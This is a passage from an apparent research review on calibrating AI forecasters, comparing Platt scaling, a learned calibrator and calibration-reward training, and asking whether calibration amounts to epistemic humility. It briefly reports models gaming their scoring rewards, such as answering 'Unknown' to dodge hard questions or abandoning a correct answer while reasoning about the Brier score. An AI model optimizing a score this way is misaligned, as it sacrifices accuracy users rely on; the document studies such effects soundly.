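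Neither step did much for the complete system. Its Brier index, on which higher is better, rose from 73.4 to 73.8 with the correction, a difference that could be due to chance. The gains from calibration were significant only in a simpler version in which the model had no search or tools, though the paper's abstract describes them as significant without that limit. When its prompt included base rates and crowd forecasts, that version improved from 65.3 to 68.0 with separate offsets and not at all with a single correction.

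Some of the error that the offsets corrected came from the base rates themselves. On questions drawn from datasets, the model without search scored 59.8 unaided and 51.9 when given the base rates. It would have scored 58.3 by simply copying them. When other researchers added base rates to everyday scenarios, biases disappeared, but those base rates described the exact case. Murphy's base rates covered a whole source, such as all share-price questions, and the model seems to have used them badly.

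### A second model that corrects the first

Platt scaling adjusts every 70% forecast by the same amount, whatever the question. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) instead train a small language model, the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, to use both the question and another model's forecast to produce a better forecast. The calibrator has about a billion parameters and doesn't need access to the other model's internals.

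The calibrator outputs a range of possible probabilities, described by a mixture of beta distributions. A beta distribution has two parameters, *α* and *β*, and its average is *α*/(*α* + *β*). Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both average 60%, but the first has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points and the second 20. The narrower distribution would suit a well-understood process that succeeds 60% of the time, and the wider one a question about which little is known. The mixture's average is the corrected forecast, and its spread shows how uncertain that forecast is.

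The calibrator can't learn this difference from outcomes alone, because both distributions give the event the same 60% chance. Dai and colleagues therefore also train it to match human forecasts, using the spread of individual forecasts on Metaculus and how much the price moved over time on Polymarket. Price movement is a rough substitute, since a price can move because of news rather than because traders disagree.

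The calibrator was trained on 7,824 questions from the two platforms. On 1,614 later questions, it improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125 and its calibration error from 0.104 to 0.027. Platt scaling achieved most of the same improvement, with a Brier score of 0.129 and a calibration error of 0.034. But Platt scaling can't change which events a model ranks as more likely, so AUROC stayed at 0.723, while the calibrator raised it to 0.742. The human crowd's Brier score was 0.061, far better than any corrected model's.

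The team then tried the same corrections, without refitting them, on 3,208 questions from Kalshi:

| | Qwen3-32B: Brier score | Qwen3-32B: calibration error | Qwen3-8B: Brier score | Qwen3-8B: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own forecast | 0.238 | 0.097 | 0.258 | 0.116 |
| Platt scaling | 0.251 | 0.148 | 0.258 | 0.146 |
| Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.228 | 0.059 | 0.235 | 0.061 |

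Platt scaling made calibration worse for both models. Base rates may explain why. On the original test, Platt scaling brought four very different models to almost the same accuracy, 82 to 83%. That would happen if about 17% of events occurred and the correction pushed nearly every forecast below 50%. On Kalshi, no method got more than 61% right, so outcomes there were probably more evenly split, and lowering every forecast would make calibration worse. Training doesn't avoid the problem either. A Qwen3-32B model trained on scored forecasts in the *Future-as-Label* experiment did worse on Kalshi than the untrained version (0.258 against 0.238).

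The calibrator may do better because its input includes the question, which lets it treat each kind of event differently. Its Brier scores on Kalshi are still modest, since always answering 50% would score 0.25.

Dai and colleagues describe the models' own forecasts as overconfident, whereas Alur and colleagues describe theirs as underconfident. The two groups tested different models on different questions, and Alur and colleagues corrected an average of ten runs, which is less extreme than a single forecast. Murphy found that even a single system's forecasts were overconfident on Polymarket and underconfident on economic and weather data. So nobody can tell whether to make a model's forecasts more or less extreme without a track record on similar questions.

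### Where AI forecasters stand against people

The best systems are now about level with the best people on short, clearly defined questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters on Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, well within the range of chance (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

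Individually, the professionals still did better than the bots. Four of the ten beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

Wilson's results also show why it helps to weight by track record. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, far more than the team of ten. Similarly, when Murphy added two weaker models to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the forecasts on ForecastBench got worse. The three models made similar mistakes, so the weaker ones added error without much new information.

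The Metaculus Cup is open to people and machines. de Neufville (2026), who works with one of the competing AI companies, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot led the summer contest on August 20 with 661 points, ahead of two people with 621 and 588. When the contest ended in September, AI systems held the top two places, according to the news agency AFP, and no AI had won before. One contest is weak evidence about whether people or bots forecast better, and bots have an advantage because they can keep updating their forecasts without getting tired.

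The latest published comparison on ForecastBench is the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026. The top AI entry, a system from the company Cassi AI, was not statistically distinguishable from superforecasters (p = 0.41), and neither were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets.

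The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions. The institute adjusts statistically for difficulty, but the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

The market questions are also an imperfect test of independent judgement, because systems can see the crowd's forecast. Murphy found that none of four leading systems, including an earlier version of Cassi's, did significantly better on market questions from late 2025 than copying that forecast, although his own system did. Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.075 on ForecastBench's market questions when it could see prices and 0.085 when it couldn't, while superforecasters scored 0.074.

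### How much of this comes from the model?

Murphy's experiments give the clearest breakdown, although the starting points differ slightly from row to row:

| Change to the system | Change in Brier index |
|---|---|
| Remove search | −4.6 |
| Use Kimi K2 instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro | −3.0 |
| Use Gemini 3 Flash instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.3 |
| Use one run instead of five | −1.2 |
| Leave out the statistical correction | −0.4 (not significant) |
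| Show the crowd's forecast | +3.7 |

Search and the choice of model mattered most, and pooling helped less. Some of the remaining skill also comes from outside the language model, because the complete system answers the weather questions, which are a fifth of those drawn from datasets, with a simple formula based on past temperatures.

In Alur and colleagues' system, correction and search contributed more equally on ForecastBench. Platt scaling improved the score by about 0.005 to 0.006, and search improved it by 0.009. Search mattered far more on live markets. On 64 questions that closed within days of the forecasts, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, which is worse than always answering 50%. Pooling or stretching the forecasts made without search could not have closed that gap.

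The choice of model also made a large difference. On the harder market test, the pipeline without a supervisor scored 0.149 with GPT-4o and 0.124 with o3. That gap is more than twice the combined gain from pooling and correction on ForecastBench. A newer model didn't always help, though. GPT-5 scored 0.141, worse than o3.

Nobody has tested the leading systems of 2026 with and without each part, and many companies keep their methods private, so these breakdowns only roughly explain the current standings. Metaculus concluded from a survey of 39 bot developers in fall 2025 that when everyone uses a leading model, the system around it makes a much larger difference. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialized forecasting systems. If so, the search, pooling, correction and extra training in those systems together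 add about as much as six months of progress in the underlying models.

### Should developers correct the forecast or the model?

The case for correcting forecasts from outside the model is strong where it applies. Platt scaling is one line of arithmetic, works with models whose weights are secret, and is easy to check or remove. It can also compete with training the model to be calibrated. On the original test questions, Dai and colleagues' calibrator brought Qwen3-8B without forecasting training to a Brier score of 0.137. OpenForecaster, the same model trained on about 50,000 news questions, scored 0.157. Adding the calibrator improved OpenForecaster's score to 0.136, so developers can use both methods.

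The comparison somewhat favours the calibrator, because it was trained on questions from the same platforms as the test. On Kalshi its lead over OpenForecaster was smaller, 0.235 against 0.244. Outside correction needs resolved questions of the right kind, and most questions people ask a chatbot never get a clear "yes" or "no". Training the model itself also needs resolved questions, but it at least changes the model that people talk to.

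Correcting a forecast outside the model doesn't change the model's own output. Platt scaling turns the 97% forecast about Cielo's record into 99.8%, but the accompanying explanation still supports 97%. A user who asks the model directly gets the uncorrected number or a confident sentence with no number.

Dai and colleagues also found that the models' confidence ratings had little to do with how wrong their forecasts were. The calibrator's spread was a much better guide to the error, but the model doesn't learn from it which of its own forecasts are less reliable.

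## Does calibration learned from forecasting carry over to other tasks?

Training, unlike outside correction, could in principle improve a model's calibration on anything people ask, but only if the improvement transfers to tasks that differ from those used in training. In people, this transfer was modest at best. In language models, calibration learned from forecasting has carried over well to new questions of the same kind, unevenly to other platforms and question formats, and at least partly to factual and scientific questions.

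Most of this evidence comes from experiments described earlier. For comparison, Damani, Puri and colleagues (*Beyond Binary Rewards*, 2025) taught models calibration with factual questions and mathematics instead of forecasting.

| What changes between training and test | Example | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the questions | News questions from later months | Turtel and colleagues; Chandak and colleagues |
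| The platform or the question format | From open-ended questions to yes/no ones | Dai and colleagues; Chandak and colleagues; Ye and colleagues |
| The subject | From forecasts to trivia or science | Chandak and colleagues; Damani and colleagues |
| The whole setting | From answers with a probability attached to ordinary conversation | None of these five |

### Less confident or better informed?

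A model can become better calibrated on an unfamiliar task by learning which of its answers are likely to be right. It can also do so without any self-knowledge, by lowering its confidence in everything.

Suppose a model says it is 70% sure of every answer, and after some training it says 20% every time. These are its Brier scores on two quizzes:

| | Hard quiz (10% right) | Easy quiz (90% right) |
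|---|---|---|
| Always says 70% | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Always says 20% | 0.10 | 0.58 |

Training reduced the model's calibration error on the hard quiz from 0.60 to 0.10. But the model still gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence, which becomes clear on the easy quiz. The people Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained had a milder version of this problem, since their confidence rose much less than their accuracy when the questions got easier.

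Training on forecasts could easily have this effect because forecasting is hard. OpenForecaster, the model that Chandak and colleagues trained on about 50,000 news questions, got only 33% of its test questions right, so low confidence was usually the correct response, whatever the question.

Two checks help to tell the difference. The first is AUROC, which stays at 0.5 if a model gives every answer the same confidence, however low. The second compares the model's Brier score with *a*(1−*a*), the score that a model with accuracy *a* would get by stating *a* every time, which is at most 0.25. A model with a Brier score above *a*(1−*a*) would have done better to state *a* every time than to vary its confidence as it did.

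Chandak and colleagues followed a few questions through OpenForecaster's training, and one of them shows both kinds of change, a simple cut in confidence and a more careful reading of the question. The question was who would give Harvard a week to hand over records about its exchange visitors. At first the model answered Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, with 95% confidence, because its articles described a 72-hour deadline she had set. Halfway through training it still answered Noem, but with 70% confidence. Later it used the question's background, which referred to the secretary of state, and correctly answered Marco Rubio, again with 70% confidence.

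The opposite happened on a question about which Australian state besides New South Wales a storm would hit. The model started with the right answer, Victoria, at 85%, and ended with Queensland at 60%. Just before the final answer, its reasoning included a reminder to maximize its Brier score and the question of whether 40% or 50% would be better.

A variant of OpenForecaster shows that calibration and discrimination can come apart over a whole test set. It first learned from another model's written reasoning and then had the usual training on forecasts. It was more accurate than the standard version and its calibration was nearly perfect, yet its overall score was slightly lower. On the adapted Brier score that the researchers use, where higher is better, the average works out as

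$$\text{accuracy}^2 + \text{resolution} - \text{miscalibration}$$

If accuracy rose and miscalibration fell, a lower score means resolution must have fallen too. The variant's confidence matched its accuracy more closely on average but was less useful for telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

### New questions, platforms and formats

Transfer to new questions of the same kind is well established. Turtel and colleagues compared five scoring rules as rewards, and all five significantly improved Brier scores on new questions, four at the 1% level and Beta(8,8) at the 5% level. They tested significance by resampling the questions 2,000 times, which accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not in a single training run. With most of the rules, calibration improved much more than discrimination.

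Chandak and colleagues made their test slightly harder by using different news outlets for the training and test questions. OpenForecaster trained on questions written from Forbes, CNN, the Hindustan Times, Deutsche Welle and the Irish Times, and was tested on questions from Al Jazeera, Time, the Independent, Fox News and NDTV. Its accuracy and calibration still improved. All the models' scores declined from May to August 2025, as events moved further from the models' training data, but the models trained on forecasting still scored higher than the versions without that training.

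Improvements can also carry over from one forecasting platform to another. In a separate experiment, the same team trained a model on 20,000 yes/no questions from Manifold, a prediction market, and its forecasts on Metaculus improved.

The form of the question mattered more. The team gave three copies of Qwen3-8B equally large training sets and tested them on open-ended news questions. On the adapted Brier score, where zero is what a model gets by stating no confidence in anything, the results were:

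| Training questions | Score on open-ended questions |
|---|---|
| None | −0.009 |
| 20,000 yes/no | 0.004 |
| 10,000 of each | 0.065 |
| 20,000 open-ended | 0.086 |

Months of simulated practice on yes/no questions barely improved the model's forecasts on questions answered with a name or place, and practice on those barely improved its yes/no forecasts. The order of the questions also affected the results. In the final version, the researchers had to keep the two formats in separate batches to get good results on yes/no questions.

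The results on Kalshi are weak. In tests by Dai and colleagues, OpenForecaster's training improved the Brier score from 0.258 to 0.244, slightly better than the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50%, while the *Future-as-Label* training made its model worse. The team's external calibrator beat both trained forecasters on calibration and Brier score.

### OpenForecaster's training on another model

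The most direct challenge to OpenForecaster's training comes from Ye and colleagues, who tried it on GLM-4.5-Air and had the model search for its own evidence. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and lower Brier scores are better:

| | Forecast-Dojo | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.771 | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.731 (0.685–0.777) | 0.612 (0.561–0.664) |
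| GLM-4.5-Air, OpenForecaster's training | 0.765 (0.719–0.809) | 0.583 (0.545–0.622) |

On Forecast-Dojo, the trained model did hardly better than assigning equal probability to every option. It picked the right outcome slightly more often than before training (42.8% of the time, up from 41.6%), so it was the probabilities that got worse. A log score measured against the crowd's forecast also worsened.

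The intervals overlap too much to establish either the loss on one test or the gain on the other. Ye and colleagues attribute the disappointing result to the model searching less after training, and the one-answer format probably hurt as well.

The base model, the platform, the format and the need to search all changed at once in this experiment, so it can't show which change did the harm. It does show that the training doesn't reliably produce a calibrated forecaster in every setting. AlphaBet, which started from the same model but practised with the search tools and question format used in the test, did much better.

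### Are long-range forecasts more consistent?

Researchers can also test forecasts before the events happen by checking whether they contradict each other. If a model gives a treaty a 60% chance of being signed by 2028 and a 50% chance of not being signed by then, someone could sell it a bet on each side that pays $1 if it wins, collect $1.10 and pay out exactly $1 whatever happens. Paleka and other researchers built ten such checks from questions that resolve as late as 2028. Their "arbitrage" measure is based on the profit a bettor could guarantee from the contradictions. Their "frequentist" measure compares each contradiction with what random noise could produce.

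OpenForecaster trained mostly on events a few months away at most, so these questions test whether its habits extend to longer horizons. This is how its violations compared with those of the untrained model:

| Check | What consistency requires | Arbitrage | Frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|
| And | "A and B" is no likelier than A alone | −75% | −42% |
| Consequence | If A guarantees B, then B is at least as likely as A | −67% | −39% |
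| Paraphrase | Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | −33% | −17% |
| Or | "A or B" is at least as likely as A alone | −12% | +28% |
| Negation | A and "not A" add up to 100% | +46% | +37% |
| All ten checks | | −15% | −4% |

The main text of the paper gives much larger improvements, of 44% on the arbitrage measure and 19% on the frequentist one. Those figures don't match the paper's detailed results, in which the average arbitrage violation fell from 0.031 to 0.026 and the average frequentist violation from 0.172 to 0.165. These are the 15% and 4% improvements in the table. A post about the project, *OpenForecaster*, also gives the smaller figures. The larger ones may be left over from an earlier draft.

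The worst result was on negation, the simplest rule. This may be because training lowered all of the model's forecasts. Halving every forecast, for example, would turn forecasts of 60% and 40% for two paraphrases into 30% and 20%, which are closer together. But it would also turn consistent forecasts of 50% for an event and 50% for its opposite into 25% each. That would fit the improvement on paraphrases and the decline on negation, though it doesn't explain why "or" got worse on one measure. Nobody seems to have checked whether the trained model's forecasts for an event and its opposite add up to more or less than 100%.

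Consistency also requires no skill, since a forecaster who says 50% to everything passes all five checks in the table. In the study that introduced the checks, consistent models tended to forecast better, but a 4 to 15% reduction in violations is too small for us to infer much about a model's accuracy in 2028.

### From forecasts to exam questions

Chandak and colleagues tested whether calibration carries over to other subjects by giving OpenForecaster three standard tests without any articles to read. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects. They report that the model was better calibrated on all three after its training on forecasts than before. *Curating the Future*, the 2026 conference version of the paper, still lists calibration among the training's main benefits.

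This is the best evidence that forecasting practice teaches something general, and it is surprising given how poorly the training carried over between yes/no and open-ended forecasts. One reason could be that on all three tests, as in training, the model gives one answer and the probability that it is right. Perhaps changing the subject affects calibration less than changing what the probability refers to.

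A general cut in confidence might also explain the result, because it would help on any test where the untrained model was overconfident. It would help most on SimpleQA, where a model of this size knows few of the answers, and could do harm on easier questions. Improvement on all three tests is therefore mild evidence that training did more than lower the model's confidence in general, but the untrained model may have been overconfident on all three.

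Chandak and colleagues suggest replacing any answer below 10% confidence with "I do not know". This works only if low-confidence answers are wrong more often than the others. A model that had only learned to lower its average confidence would discard right and wrong answers alike.

Qwen3-8B, the model OpenForecaster was trained from, had already been through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which tends to make models overconfident. Part of OpenForecaster's improvement on science questions may therefore have come from correcting that overconfidence. If so, training with a proper scoring rule on almost any material might have had the same effect.

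### Calibration learned from facts and mathematics

Damani and colleagues tested this idea with a method they call RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and receives

$$R = \mathbf{1}_{\text{correct}} - (q - \mathbf{1}_{\text{correct}})^2$$

where the indicator is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The first term is needed because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence. With both terms, a model that honestly reports its chance *p* of being right scores *p*² on average, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

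The log score wouldn't work in place of the Brier score here. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would receive an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would receive zero. The deliberately wrong answer would get the higher reward whenever the model's best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

This is the same reward that led Chandak and colleagues' model to answer "Unknown" so often, but it didn't cause that problem here, probably because these questions were easier than the forecasting questions. Raising the chance of being right from 60% to 65% adds about eight times as much to the average reward as raising it from 5% to 10%.

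The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. Every question came with eight paragraphs. The researchers had removed one of the two needed paragraphs from a third of the questions, and both from another third. This is close to a direct exercise in epistemic humility, because the model has to notice when evidence is missing. They trained other copies on 15,000 mathematics problems.

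On new HotpotQA questions, a model trained with RLCR had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for right answers. Their accuracy was almost the same (62.1% and 63.0%, respectively). The next table shows results on subjects the models had not trained on. Models trained on HotpotQA were tested on six other datasets, including SimpleQA, GPQA and two sets of mathematics problems, and models trained on mathematics were tested on five.

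| Trained on | Method | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Untrained | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| | Right-or-wrong reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | The same, with a separate classifier | 53.9% | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Untrained | 47.8% | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| | Right-or-wrong reward | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
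| | The same, with a separate classifier | 52.5% | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| | Worked examples, then RLCR | 43.8% | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

The HotpotQA model with the right-or-wrong reward was wrong 46% of the time, and its Brier score and calibration error were both 0.46, as they would be if it claimed to be certain of every answer. If it had stated its average accuracy every time, its Brier score would have been about 0.25. Lowering its confidence equally on every answer could therefore explain most of the improvement from 0.46 to RLCR's 0.21, but not the last 0.04 or the rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.68. The RLCR model had learned something about which of its answers were more likely to be right, and this carried over to subjects it had not been trained on.

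The models trained on mathematics did less well. Ordinary RLCR scored 0.28, which is worse than always giving 50% confidence, and had an AUROC of 0.60. A version first trained on 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty scored 0.24 with an AUROC of 0.66, but its accuracy on other subjects fell below that of the untrained model. Damani and colleagues suspect that the worked examples made it lose some of what it had learned before.

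The separate classifier was a second language model trained to predict whether the first one's answers were right. On new mathematics problems, it separated right from wrong answers better than ordinary RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. On other subjects, its AUROC fell to 0.55, below RLCR's 0.60. This somewhat supports training the model itself instead of correcting it from outside. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model judging its own work can use whatever it represented internally while solving the problem, but they didn't test this.

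The researchers tested whether reasoning about doubt in writing helps. When they had the HotpotQA RLCR model skip its written analysis, its Brier score on other subjects worsened from 0.21 to 0.26, about the level of a constant guess. Asking the right-or-wrong model to write the same kind of analysis improved its score only from 0.46 to 0.41. As with the advice about base rates, an instruction helped much less than training, although here the trained model also needed the written reasoning.

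Even the best RLCR model had a calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar subjects, compared with 0.03 on HotpotQA. Its confidence in competing answers to the same question added up to about 100% on HotpotQA but to more than that elsewhere. This resembles OpenForecaster's trouble with negation, since both models learned to give a reasonable confidence for one answer without learning to keep it consistent with their confidence in the alternatives.

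### Is forecasting a better teacher than exams?

None of these experiments directly compares training on forecasting with training on mathematics or trivia. OpenForecaster and the RLCR models were both tested on SimpleQA and a version of GPQA, but they started from different models, only one of which had already been trained to reason through reinforcement learning. A difference in their results could come from the starting models as easily as from the training material.

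The closest thing to a direct comparison is between training on HotpotQA and training on mathematics, which used the same starting model and the same reward. Calibration learned from HotpotQA carried over better to other tasks. The two groups of models were evaluated on partly different tests, so the gap is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that the training material affects how well calibration carries over. One plausible reason is that the HotpotQA questions were designed to vary in how much evidence they supplied.

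Some future events are nearly certain and others are open, and no amount of skill removes the doubt, so forecasters get constant practice at making sincere estimates of 30% or 60%. A model that keeps improving at mathematics eventually gets nearly everything right, and then it has little reason to assign its answers any probability but 99%. Forecasting questions about events after a model's training data ended also have answers that it can't have memorized.

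Exams give cleaner feedback than forecasts, because a wrong answer to a sum always reflects a mistake. They may also be closer to what users need. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug's side effects wants it to indicate how reliable its answer is, and a model could learn a lot from forecasting about how often governments fall without learning to do this. It might learn only to give low confidence on questions about the future.

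Forecasting datasets can also be narrow. About 45% of the answers in OpenForecaster's training data are people's names, and another 20% are locations. According to the post on OpenForecaster, 81% of the questions in Prophet Arena are about sports, and a model trained on such questions would probably learn about sports rather than how to forecast.

Researchers could run a fairly simple controlled test by training copies of one model on forecasts, mathematics, trivia or a mixture of the three, while keeping the reward, answer format, number of questions and amount of computation the same. The questions would need to be equally hard for the untrained model. Otherwise, the copy trained on the hardest questions would learn the lowest confidence and seem the most humble on any difficult test. Each kind of training would need several runs, because results can differ noticeably between runs with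 the same reward.

Every copy would then be tested on all three areas and on some that none had been trained on, such as law or medicine. The tests should include easy questions, on which a well-calibrated model ought to be confident. The most important control would be the untrained model with a simple statistical correction fitted to each set of training questions. If a trained copy did no better than that control on a new subject, only a change in its average confidence would have carried over. Reporting AUROC and accuracy alongside calibration would also show whether any gain came with a loss of other abilities.

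### What about ordinary conversation?

In all of these experiments, researchers prompted the model for a probability. People who chat with a model rarely ask for one, and they usually get a few paragraphs containing many claims, some better supported than others. A model could have learned to give calibrated probabilities when prompted while its prose still sounds as confident as before. Chandak and colleagues left long written forecasts out of their work because it is unclear how to grade them.

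One could have the model estimate a probability that the user doesn't see and then adjust its reply to match, as in the suggested rule of saying "I do not know" below 10%. But that threshold is very low. Under the scoring scheme that Kalai and colleagues proposed, a confidence target of 10% suits someone for whom a wrong answer does only a ninth as much harm as a right answer does good. Everyone else would still get answers that had a 15% or 40% chance of being right but were stated as facts. A patient would also want a different threshold from someone settling a bet in a pub.

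Other researchers have worked on the wording directly. Damani and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Mielke and others trained a model to phrase its replies according to a separate estimate of how likely it was to be right. They also cite 2024 work in which Stengel-Eskin and others based a model's reward on how confident it sounded to a listener. Neither approach needs forecasts, but a model trained on forecasts could supply the estimate that the wording should match.

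Transfer to conversation wouldn't be hard to test in principle. Researchers could ask a model the same factual questions twice, once requesting a probability and once in the ordinary way, both before and after training it on forecasts. Readers who don't know the answers would then estimate how likely each ordinary reply is to be true. If their estimates became better calibrated after the training, and better at separating true replies from false ones, calibration would have carried over to the model's ordinary replies. If only the model's stated probabilities improved, the training would not have helped users who never ask for them.

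## Is a well-calibrated model epistemically humble?

A calibrated model states no more confidence than its record supports, which is one of the three parts of epistemic humility. Calibration also helps a model admit ignorance, but it guarantees very little about whether the model will revise its views when the evidence warrants it. A good calibration record can hide several failures that matter to users.

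### Why calibration is a good place to start

A model can easily imitate humility by apologizing and adding "I could be wrong" to every answer, regardless of what it knows. This doesn't improve its Brier score, which depends only on the probabilities it stated and what happened, so anyone who knows the outcomes can check the score.

The Brier score also penalizes underconfidence as much as overconfidence. Assigning 90% to claims that are right 60% of the time adds 0.09 to a model's score, and so does assigning 60% to claims that are right 90% of the time. A developer who trained only against overconfidence might end up with an underconfident model. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested eight calibration experts, and all of them had overcorrected in this way.

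Admitting ignorance also improves a model's score. On a yes/no question about which a model knows nothing, answering 50% brings a penalty of 0.25, while claiming certainty brings an average penalty of 0.5. The reward can even lead a model to admit ignorance too readily, as with the model that learned to answer "Unknown" instead of working on hard questions.

### Owning one's limitations

Many philosophers think humility takes more than accurate confidence. In *Intellectual Humility: Owning Our Limitations* (2017), Dennis Whitcomb, Heather Battaly, Jason Baehr and Daniel Howard-Snyder define it as paying proper attention to one's intellectual limitations and owning them. Someone who owns a limitation believes she has it, admits it and deals with it, cares about it, and regrets it without becoming defensive. On this account, a person who dwells on her limitations and defers to everyone is servile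 rather than humble, because she isn't paying them the proper kind of attention.

Suppose a financial adviser thinks there is a 40% chance that her figures are out of date, and says so, but then builds a client's whole pension plan on them without checking them. Her estimate may be perfectly calibrated, but she hasn't acted on it. The FutureSim agents that treated their old notes as established fact made a similar mistake.

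Nobody knows how to test whether a model cares about its limitations or regrets them, and a user who wants a reliable answer doesn't need to know whether it does. But researchers can test whether it checks a doubtful figure before using it. Other philosophers have less demanding definitions of intellectual humility. Ian Church and Justin Barrett define it roughly as accurately tracking how well supported one's own beliefs are, which is much closer to calibration.

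Psychologists study a related trait that Jonathan Baron named actively open-minded thinking, which means looking for reasons why one might be wrong and weighing them fairly. They measure it with questionnaires, asking, for instance, whether people should consider evidence against their beliefs. In three studies published in 2013, Uriel Haran, Ilana Ritov and Barbara Mellers had people estimate uncertain quantities, and varied how much control people had over the amount of information they gathered first. Of the traits measured, which included grit and enjoyment of thinking, only actively open-minded thinking predicted accuracy. Open-minded people were more accurate because they gathered more information.

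The Good Judgment Project's evidence for this link was mixed. If open-mindedness works mainly by making people look for more evidence, calibration is a poor measure of it, because a forecaster who never looks for contrary evidence can still be calibrated by staying close to the base rate. Resolution would be a better sign of open-mindedness, though it also depends on knowledge and ability.

### Right on average, wrong about children

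Suppose a medical chatbot states 70% confidence in each of 1,000 diagnoses, and 700 turn out to be right:

| Patients | Diagnoses | Stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 800 | 70% | 80% |
| Children | 200 | 70% | 30% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 70% | 70% |

Its expected calibration error is zero, yet a parent who trusted the 70% would be badly misled.

A Brier score would partly expose the problem. The chatbot scores 0.21, but it would have scored 0.17 by saying 80% for adults and 30% for children, so training on that score would reward it for distinguishing the two groups. Developers can also measure calibration separately for each group. Computer scientists call a model "multicalibrated" if it is calibrated on each group in a large collection of overlapping groups. Checking this takes a lot of data, because measuring one group's accuracy with a standard error of 5 percentage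 points requires about 100 settled cases. Developers also have to identify which groups to check.

Questions on which a model keeps making the same mistake are an especially hard group to spot. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict whether they would get factual multiple-choice questions right. The models' confidence came to track their accuracy on questions close to the training data, but in other subjects it tracked how consistently they would give the same answer.

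Consistency is often a reasonable clue to accuracy, but it fails when a model has firmly learned something false. Yax and colleagues found that models learned to track consistency early in training and did so across datasets, but learned to track accuracy later and only on questions similar to those in training. Calibration training may therefore leave a model confident in the errors that a user is least likely to notice.

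### Questions that nobody will settle

Calibration can't be scored on questions about values, such as whether a country should legalize euthanasia, because no outcome will settle them. On such questions, humility is more a matter of making clear that an answer rests on a value judgement that others may reject. OpenAI (2025) drew a similar distinction in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It told models to present opinions as subjective instead of expressing uncertainty about them.

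We can check forecasts of rare events against outcomes, but we learn very little from doing so. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 1,000 unrelated disasters a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening this year, and another gives each a 1 in 10,000 chance. The first forecaster's estimates imply a 37% chance that none happens, and the second's imply a 90% chance. If none happens, that favours the second forecaster by only about 2.5 to 1, although their estimates differ by a factor of ten. The Brier score hardly helps. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the second forecaster's error worsens their expected score by less than a millionth of a point per question.

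A good record on questions that close within months is weak evidence that a forecaster will be well calibrated about the next century, because calibration has carried over unevenly even from one forecasting platform to another. The usual suggestion to judge forecasters on questions that do resolve is still sensible, since someone who is overconfident about next month probably shouldn't be trusted about 2100. It is also sensible to break distant questions into nearer ones where possible and to check whether long-range forecasts contradict each other.

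### Outcomes nobody listed

A forecaster who splits 100% of the probability among three candidates gives none to a fourth. Sarfati and colleagues saw something similar in Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model trained to forecast. They made it answer open-ended news questions immediately, without reasoning, and looked at which answers it gave some probability. When its first choice was wrong, the right answer was usually not among them. When allowed to reason, the model corrected only 4% of these wrong answers and settled on the same wrong answer in 72% of cases.

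A simple partial remedy is to add "something else" to the list and score it like any other outcome. Questions that ask for one answer and a probability do this automatically, because 40% confidence in one answer leaves 60% for all other possibilities combined, including those the model never considered.

Estimating the probability of "something else" is harder. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a list of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers left out several major causes, people raised the probability of "all other problems" by far too little. A forecaster can also put a well-judged 20% on "something else" and still not know what to prepare for. The Good Judgment Project's course taught people to think about wildcards, but a score only measures whether they assigned wildcards enough probability.

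### What forecasting models represent but don't state

Sarfati and colleagues' finding that a model's activations can yield better-calibrated probabilities than its written confidence comes mainly from a smaller model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes, and the researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether each answer would turn out right. The model itself didn't change. They then compared the probe's probabilities with the model's stated ones on new questions, and did the same for two general-purpose models:

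| | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
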